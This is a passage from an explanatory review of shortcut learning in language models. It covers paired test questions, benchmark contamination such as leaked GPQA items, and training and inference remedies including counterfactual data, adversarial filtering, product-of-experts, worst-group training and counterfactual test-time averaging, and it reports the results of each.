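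A right answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since a model that always recommends driving would also give it. To address this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by at most a few words. In one pair, replacing *couch* with *lamp* makes the object light enough to carry, which reverses the right choice. Five people judged each question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. In the table, the last column is the average of the other two, so a program that always assumes the hidden problem is present would score 50.

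| Right answers (%) | Hidden problem present | Hidden problem removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 70.5 |
| People | 96 | 90 | 93.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly when there was a hidden problem, but it also answered as if there were one in almost a fifth of the other cases. All ten models in the study leaned the same way, so a test with only hidden-problem questions would have overrated them all. Most of the real problems that the models overlooked were ones where something, such as the car, had to be at the destination. The models were right on 73 per cent of these questions, compared with 92 to 100 per cent of other kinds, and GPT-5.4 was right on only 47 per cent.

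The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. The models also had to choose between two options without explaining, unlike in ordinary use, and some models' training data may have included the original question after it became popular online. Even so, the pairs show that several of the strongest mid-2026 models tracked the hidden condition most of the time. They still relied partly on the shortcut, much as the inference models in the earlier tests combined cues with a real comparison of the sentences.

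### Leaked test questions

The most direct way to inflate a score is to train on the test itself, and developers can do this by accident, as in the well-documented case of Soofi S. To improve the model late in training, its developers prepared rephrased questions from the training parts of 25 benchmarks. They did not intend to include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. GPQA has no training part, but its publishers had released the whole test in one file, labelled *train* by default. The program that assembled the data relied only on labels, so it took the test questions, rephrased them in English and added German machine translations.

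Outsiders found the GPQA questions in the published data shortly after the release in July 2026. Droste and colleagues confirmed the mistake, withdrew the model's GPQA scores and recalculated its averages without them. They also found that three other benchmarks had leaked in the same way, but they had not reported scores on those.

Their training records show how hard such a leak is to notice. During the second of the three phases of training, the score on the hardest part of GPQA rose from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent without any sudden jump. Scores also rose by 18.3 points on a programming test and by 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions, so the GPQA gain did not stand out. Nobody can say how many of the 11 points came from the leak, because the model was improving in general and no version was trained without the leaked questions. A search for exact copies would probably have missed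 these questions too, since they were paraphrases and translations.

Outsiders could find this leak only because the data were open. For closed models, they have to look for traces of a leak in the output. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports such a check on a benchmark of real programming errors from public software projects. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original programmer's correction or exact details of the task description for some problems. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because it judged that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test had been in a model's training data.

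GPQA is no longer useful for comparing the best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45 per cent as of September 2026, with the next two models within a point. The company no longer runs the test on new releases. A score that high could reflect skill, leaked questions or both, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

### Proofs that nobody had written

An unsolved problem in mathematics avoids this uncertainty. It is the strictest kind of post-cutoff test, because no solution existed for the model to copy during training. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt in May 2026. The essay contrasts such successes with an earlier critique by researchers at Apple, who found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on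 surprisingly simple puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size.

Shortcuts are also a less likely explanation for a proof of an open problem than for a benchmark score. A model can pick the right one of three labels for a bad reason, and the score won't reveal it. A proof consists of its reasons, and an argument with a missing or invalid step is not a proof, so a lookup baseline would score zero on an open problem, as would a model that only reproduced familiar phrases. The training data certainly contained many of the definitions, earlier theorems and techniques that such a proof needs, but choosing among them and combining them into a new argument takes more than recall.

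When a language model solves an open problem, this refutes the strongest conclusion people have drawn from tests such as GSM-Symbolic, which is that language models can only imitate solutions they have seen. It doesn't contradict the test results themselves, because the two kinds of evidence measure different things.

A benchmark measures how often a model is right, usually on its first attempt, while a proof shows that a system can succeed at least once. With a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies every step of a proof, developers can let a system try many times and keep only what passes. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3 per cent. Not every result depends on repeated attempts, as the problem solved in a single attempt shows. By contrast, nobody checks a reply to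 a question about a car wash before the user reads it.

The situations also differ in whether a shortcut is available. When a question looks like thousands of others, a familiar cue usually gives the right answer, and a model may use it even if it could have worked the problem out. BERT did this on HANS until extra training examples made the cue useless. GPT-3.5 similarly accepted conclusions because it already classed them as true. An open problem has no familiar answer, and familiar arguments have already failed to solve it.

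More computation can change how a model reaches an answer. Models that couldn't immediately recall a stored fact about Oasis or another Wikipedia subject often could after writing out intermediate steps, and developers let their systems spend far longer on such steps for a proof than for a quick question. But on questions of the car-wash type, telling models to think step by step made almost no difference to how well they separated the two versions of a pair. Success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of how a model will handle an everyday question with a misleading cue, even when that question is much easier.

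## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce reliance on shortcuts by changing the training data, changing how a model learns from the data, or correcting its predictions afterwards. Any of these can lower accuracy on data that resemble the training set, because a shortcut is by definition useful there. A fair test therefore needs one score on such data and another on data where the shortcut misleads.

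### Changing the training data

Extra examples can remove a particular shortcut completely, as they did when BERT trained on pairs from HANS's own templates. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) sought a broader fix in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews and inference examples so that the correct label was reversed, changing as little else as possible. A word that stays in both versions then occurs once with each label, so its associations with the two labels cancel out.

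Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the rewritten ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each kind of text as those trained on that kind alone. The main expense is human labour. The words that workers insert or delete also remain as predictive as before. If many workers reverse a sentence's meaning by adding *not*, the new data will still contain the old negation cue.

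Adversarial filtering removes easy examples from a dataset. Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, repeatedly trained simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and discarded the examples that these classifiers usually labelled correctly. Filtering SNLI lowered model accuracy from 92 to 62 per cent, while people still did well. Some of that drop is expected, since the filter keeps examples that simple models get wrong. But models trained on filtered data also did better on data from other sources, which the selection can't explain.

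Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) report both a gain and a cost from reducing reliance on shortcuts in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*. Their system answers requests about things like hotels and restaurants, and must name the right entity from a database. Existing systems did about as well as with full requests when the researchers cut each request down to frequent phrases such as *I need to*, which don't indicate what the user wants.

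To filter the examples, the researchers trained 100 linear classifiers, each on a random 30 per cent of the examples, and tested each on the rest. They dropped every example that at least three quarters of the classifiers tested on it got right, then repeated this until a round removed fewer than 500 examples. Separately, they trained BERT to represent a request the same way with and without its most predictive phrases.

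| F1 on entities | Ordinary test | Words paraphrased | Sentences inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 36.7 | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| Filtering | 31.4 | 27.2 | 21.3 |
| Phrase removal | 31.5 | 29.2 | 24.0 |
| Both | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.7 |

Together, the two remedies lowered scores on the ordinary test by 5.8 points and raised them on paraphrased requests by 18.6. At those rates, they improve the overall score when more than about 24 per cent of requests (5.8/(5.8 + 18.6)) resemble the paraphrased ones.

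### Can balancing remove every cue?

Filtering and rewriting both aim to produce data in which no simple feature predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against this aim in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. For example, a dataset might contain four reviews, with *good* and *not bad* labelled positive and *bad* and *not good* labelled negative. Each of the three words occurs once with each label, so p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word, which is the condition for a competency problem.

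Balancing only single words leaves cues such as the pair *not good*, which still predicts the negative label perfectly. That prediction is correct here, but the phrase can also mislead, as in a review that calls a film "not good but superb". A developer who goes on to balance pairs, then triples and so on will eventually balance whole texts, so that every text occurs equally often with each label and a model has nothing left to learn.

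Their second objection is that balancing can remove useful knowledge. If *Baghdad* named a person as often as a place in the training data, a name recogniser would not learn from that data that it usually names a place, and would do worse on sentences that offer no other clue. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models more context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with large labelled datasets.

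The first objection is stronger against balancing data in general than against balancing it for a known cue. Yang and colleagues gained 18.6 points without perfectly balanced data. The second objection applies to any remedy that suppresses names.

### Letting a second model absorb the cue

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, left the data alone. They first trained a limited model to use only the cue, for example by showing it hypotheses without premises. They then trained the main model in combination with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities:

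p(y | x) ∝ p_bias(y | x) × p_model(y | x)

This is a product of experts. After training, developers discard the cue model and use the main model alone.

The earlier example of a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time shows how this works. There are two labels, and the main model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. For an example that follows the cue, the combined probability of the correct label is

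(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

The residual, which determines how much the main model learns from the example, is only 0.05.

| | Share of examples | Cue model's probability for the correct label | Residual in ordinary training | Residual with the cue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that follow the cue | 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exceptions | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

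At the start of training, an example that the cue already solves changes the main model a tenth as much as it would in ordinary training, and an exception changes it almost twice as much. Across the training set, their effects on learning the cue cancel out (0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0), so training does not push the main model to learn it.

The method keeps the cue out of the main model but does not make the intended rule any easier to learn. The pull towards the intended rule is 0.095, the same as in an ordinary model that has already learned the cue. A large network can still memorise the exceptions. Mislabelled examples often look like exceptions, so they get the same heavy weight.

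Clark and colleagues reported a gain of 9 points on a question-answering test built to mislead models, and 12 points on a test of questions about images. However, discarding the cue model can lower accuracy on ordinary data. If the main model has learned the intended rule imperfectly, it might score 85 per cent where the cue alone would have scored 95. LTGR, which makes a model less confident on suspect examples, avoided such a loss on MNLI.

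Building the cue model also requires knowing what the cue is. Later versions use a small general-purpose model instead, on the assumption that it will learn mainly the easy patterns.

### Training for the worst group

Another approach divides the training examples into groups and minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss on group *g*. For natural language inference, one group could be the entailed pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation. A model that treats *not* as a sign of contradiction fails on this group, and training now has to correct that even if the group is small.

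Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training to minimise the loss on the worst group doesn't by itself help a large network. Such a network can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group even if the network has only memorised the exceptions. When they put stronger limits on how closely the network could fit the data, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on a natural language inference task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

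The method needs a group label for every training example, so developers must know the shortcut and mark where it occurs. Just Train Twice (2021) avoids this by training a first model and giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong. But when a shortcut is strong, the first model may make very few errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested Just Train Twice on film reviews in which capital letters revealed the label. The first model got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong, so there was almost nothing to reweight.

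### Making names less reliable

For name recognition, a remedy should make a model rely more on the sentence without hiding the name completely. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) first introduces a benchmark called NRB, made up of 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which a one-word name looks like one type of entity but the nearby words show that it is another. In one, *Obama* is a town in Japan, and the sentence gives its location within Fukui Prefecture.

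The researchers collected names that can refer to several things. They kept sentences in which a standard recogniser labelled the name wrongly with high confidence, but a simple model that saw only the surrounding words labelled it correctly. They also gathered 5,192 control sentences with the same names, such as one about Obama the president, in which both labelled the name correctly.

Three older systems trained on CoNLL-2003 scored between 27.6 and 38.3 on NRB, and a large BERT model scored 75.6. All four scored at least 98 on the control sentences, so unfamiliar Wikipedia text didn't cause the lower NRB scores. The NRB scores don't estimate performance on ordinary text, because the researchers selected sentences that mislead a recogniser.

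Their main remedy adds noise to names during training:

1. For most names with enough surrounding text, it picks a false type at random, such as *person* for *New York*.
2. It adds a vector to the model's representation of the name. This vector learns to make the name look like the false type.
3. The model still has to predict the true type, so it must rely more on the context.

They combined this with two simpler methods. One adds copies of training sentences with the name hidden, and the other freezes the lower half of BERT to preserve what it learned in pretraining. In the table, the permuted test is CoNLL-2003 with its names swapped regardless of type, so a city's name may replace a person's.

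| F1, large BERT model | Ordinary test | NRB | Control sentences | Permuted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 | 25.5 |
| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 32.0 |
| Noise and hidden names | 92.8 | 87.7 | 98.1 | 34.1 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 38.6 |

The rise from 25.5 to 38.6 on the permuted test needed all three methods, and half of the gain came from the noise. The score is still very low, but no system could do well on this test, because exchanging the names removes information that the task needs. In "James won the league", for example, only the name shows whether the winner is a person or a team.

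Ghaddar and colleagues found no significant loss on the ordinary English tests. They also report no significant loss overall in seven other languages, but this is less convincing because, with all three methods, the fine-tuned BERT model's score on the ordinary test fell in all seven languages, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. If the methods had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would fall once in 128 times. The loss is probably real, though small compared with the gains of 3 to 10 points on translated versions of NRB.

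### Recent training methods

Several methods from 2026 try to detect shortcut use while a model is training. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines each training example's gradient, the direction in which the example would change the model's weights. It flags an example if the gradient is poorly aligned with that of a separate validation set, or if the gradient comes mostly from the words of the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. It then gives these examples less weight and removes parts of their gradients.

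The researchers tested this on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but in 70 per cent of the training data the label depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. On examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 19.4 to 87.9 per cent. Worst-group training reached only 36.0 per cent, although it had group labels. Overall accuracy also rose, from 68.8 to 92.5 per cent, but training took about 2.5 times as long.

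The result depends on a validation set of 500 examples that all follow the true rule. A validation set from a random split would also contain the shortcut, so nothing would guide the method away from it. An obvious comparison would be to add the 500 examples to the 2,000 used for training, but Cao and colleagues don't report this. Their model also had only 3.2 million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about large language models.

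Singh worked with two existing models of about 1 billion parameters. He trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal representations, one to predict the task's label and one to predict the shortcut. Each probe defines a direction in the space of representations, and their overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them:

overlap = |**w**_task · **w**_shortcut| / (‖**w**_task‖ × ‖**w**_shortcut‖)

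A value near 0 means that the model stores the two kinds of information separately, and a value near 1 means that it barely distinguishes them. The remedy penalises overlap during fine-tuning. In the experiments below, 99 per cent of the training examples contained or followed the shortcut.

| Accuracy without the shortcut (%) | Llama 3.2: usual | Llama 3.2: penalty | Gemma 3: usual | Gemma 3: penalty |
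|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6 | 79.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Shared words (MNLI) | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Speaker labels | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 88.0 |

On data where the shortcut still worked, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The speaker labels already had little overlap with the task, which would explain why the penalty didn't help there. If that held generally, developers could check the overlap before applying a remedy. But all four gains are exactly 10.0 points, and both losses are exactly 0.2. Separate training runs would very rarely agree so closely, so these results need to be replicated independently before anyone relies on them.

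Shortcuts also affect reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chat model to give better ones. People compare two answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. It may learn to reward length or tidy formatting instead of quality. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test for this during training by changing the style of the preferred answer while trying to keep its content. The more the reward model's preference changes, the less weight the example gets:

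weight = max(0.1, 1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the average change in the difference between the two answers' scores, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. If the difference falls from 1.2 to 0.8 after the edit, *s* is 0.4 and the example gets a weight of 0.6.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse answer, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy part changed by 0.2 points or less. The gains are useful, but random guessing would score 50 per cent on these pairs, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance level.

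The weights helped only when the researchers kept updating them. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5, below the 41.3 it scored with no remedy. Liu and colleagues explain that a model has not formed its shortcuts at that point, so the test picks out the wrong examples.

### Subtracting what the names predict

A developer can also correct a finished model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, proposed a method called CoRE, which runs a relation extractor on the full sentence, on the names alone and on an input with everything hidden. It then combines the scores for each relation:

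Y_final = Y_full − λ₁ × Y_names − λ₂ × Y_empty

Y_names measures what the names suggest without the sentence, and Y_empty measures the model's general preference for certain relations. The researchers choose λ₁ and λ₂ using validation data.

In one TACRED sentence, a woman called Bibi refuses demands that she convert to Islam. The model predicted that Islam was her religion, and made the same prediction from the names alone. Suppose it gives *religion* a score of 3.0 and *no relation* 2.0 for the full sentence, and 2.5 and 0.5 for the names. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0, the final scores are 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 for *religion* and 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 for *no relation*, so the corrected answer is right. (These scores are invented, but CoRE did correct this example.)

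In the later study of replaced names, Wang and colleagues compared CoRE with simpler changes to the input:

| F1 | TACRED | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| LUKE, names kept and types added | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| LUKE, names removed and types kept | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| LUKE with CoRE | 74.6 | 61.7 |
| IRE, which already uses types | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| IRE, names removed and types kept | 60.9 | 61.3 |
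| IRE with CoRE | 74.7 | 64.2 |

CoRE raised LUKE's performance on replaced names from 45.0 to 61.7 without reducing its performance on ordinary data. This is partly because the allowed weights include zero, which would leave the model's scores unchanged, so tuning on similar data will seldom choose harmful weights.

However, most of the 16.7-point gain may come from entity types rather than the subtraction. CoRE uses types, where they are available, to rule out impossible relations, and giving LUKE the type of each entity without CoRE produced a score of 61.2, only half a point lower than with CoRE. The IRE results are better evidence for the method, because IRE already had the types and still gained 14.9 points.

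Removing the names made the scores stable, but LUKE's were very low. Hiding names doesn't always lower scores. IRE scored 61.3 on the replaced test without names, 12 points more than with them, and BERT's score on TACRED did not fall when Peng and colleagues gave it entity types instead of names. LUKE may lose more without names because its pretraining taught it special representations of entities.

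The gains would probably be smaller with ordinary new names. The name-replacement procedure searches for names that cause an error, and many of those will suggest a wrong relation by themselves, which is the effect CoRE subtracts. LUKE lost only about 7 points with names not chosen to cause errors, so a remedy could recover far less.

### Averaging over edited inputs

CoRE works inside the model's scores. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, instead edit the input. Suppose a model has to judge whether a maths solution is correct, and the user has added "I think this solution is correct". The method asks the model again with the opposite opinion and with an undecided one, then takes a weighted average of the three answers:

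f(x) = Σₛ wₛ × M(x with the shortcut set to *s*)

M is the model's probability that the solution is correct, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Every version of the input now leads to the same set of edited questions, so the result no longer depends on which opinion the user expressed.

The weights are hard to choose. Matton and colleagues prove that the best weight for *s* is the probability that *s* would accompany this content in the training data. The trained model and unlabelled test data generally aren't enough to identify the right weights, because two models trained on different data could give the same answers to every unlabelled test question and still need different weights.

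An example with two opinions shows what is at stake. Suppose that a solution's content alone makes it 80 per cent likely to be correct, and that in training a favourable opinion came with 95 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. A model that has learned this perfectly gives the solution a probability of 0.987 with the favourable opinion and 0.174 with the unfavourable one. Equal weights give 0.58, which is too low. The best weight for the favourable opinion is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and

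0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80

Equal weights still rank solutions correctly, because under the paper's assumptions a higher true probability always leads to a higher average. Their only harm is making the model over- or underconfident. The researchers can also estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text, but this requires further assumptions. Their final method runs checks that need no labels and uses equal weights if any check fails.

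The experiments tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters on the maths task and on distinguishing attorneys from paralegals, where the shortcut was gender. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking score | Maths, cue reversed | Maths, cue as in training | Occupation, cue reversed | Occupation, cue as in training |
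|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.062 | 0.961 | 0.271 | 0.988 |
| The same, with averaging | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.921 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.948 | 0.762 | 0.814 |
| The same, with averaging | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.792 | 0.792 |

Averaging did about as well as retraining on balanced data. When the user's opinion still predicted the correct answer, averaging lowered the maths score from 0.961 to 0.725, close to the 0.707 scored by a model trained on balanced data. The original score had therefore come largely from repeating the user's opinion, and losing that is a drawback only if users' opinions will stay reliable.

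The method also needs several model runs per question, and someone has to know the shortcut and all its values. An opinion has only three values here, but a name has thousands, so a developer would have to average over a sample of replacement names. Any replacement that makes the text false would distort the result.

### How far do pretraining and scale help?

Pretrained models often handle misleading examples better than older models do, even without a special remedy. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) traced this to exceptions in the fine-tuning data, meaning examples in which the cue is wrong. Pretrained models can generalise from a few exceptions, while a model trained from scratch may only memorise them. When exceptions were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as the others, but training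 on related tasks at the same time helped.

Singh's results with capital letters follow the same pattern. When the shortcut was in 90 per cent of the training reviews, Llama was 14.4 points less accurate on reviews without the shortcut than on reviews with it. At 99 per cent, its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0 per cent, about the same as guessing, compared with 93.2 per cent when the training data had no shortcut.

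The kind of pretraining matters too. BERT scored 75.5 on NRB after fine-tuning, but when Ghaddar and colleagues reset nearly all its weights to random values before fine-tuning, its score dropped to the level of the older systems. They credit BERT's pretraining to predict hidden words, which forces a model to use context. Size mattered much less. A version with 4 layers scored 52, but the large model scored no higher than the standard one, and training on a labelled dataset four times as big didn't help.

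Scale helped the reward models. Without a remedy, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.8 on the hard comparisons, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter model with the remedy. GPT-4 also scored perfectly on HANS's lexical overlap pairs without any of these methods. But models can learn shortcuts in pretraining. The models that Matton and colleagues tested without fine-tuning had not been trained on the biased maths data, yet they followed the user's opinion so closely that they scored 0.113 when it was wrong.

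The largest model given a remedy in these 2026 studies had 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the remedies would help a leading model. Only those who control a model's training can use the methods that change it, and CoRE requires access to a model's internal scores. Equal-weight averaging requires only the model's answers, so outside researchers could test it on a leading closed model.
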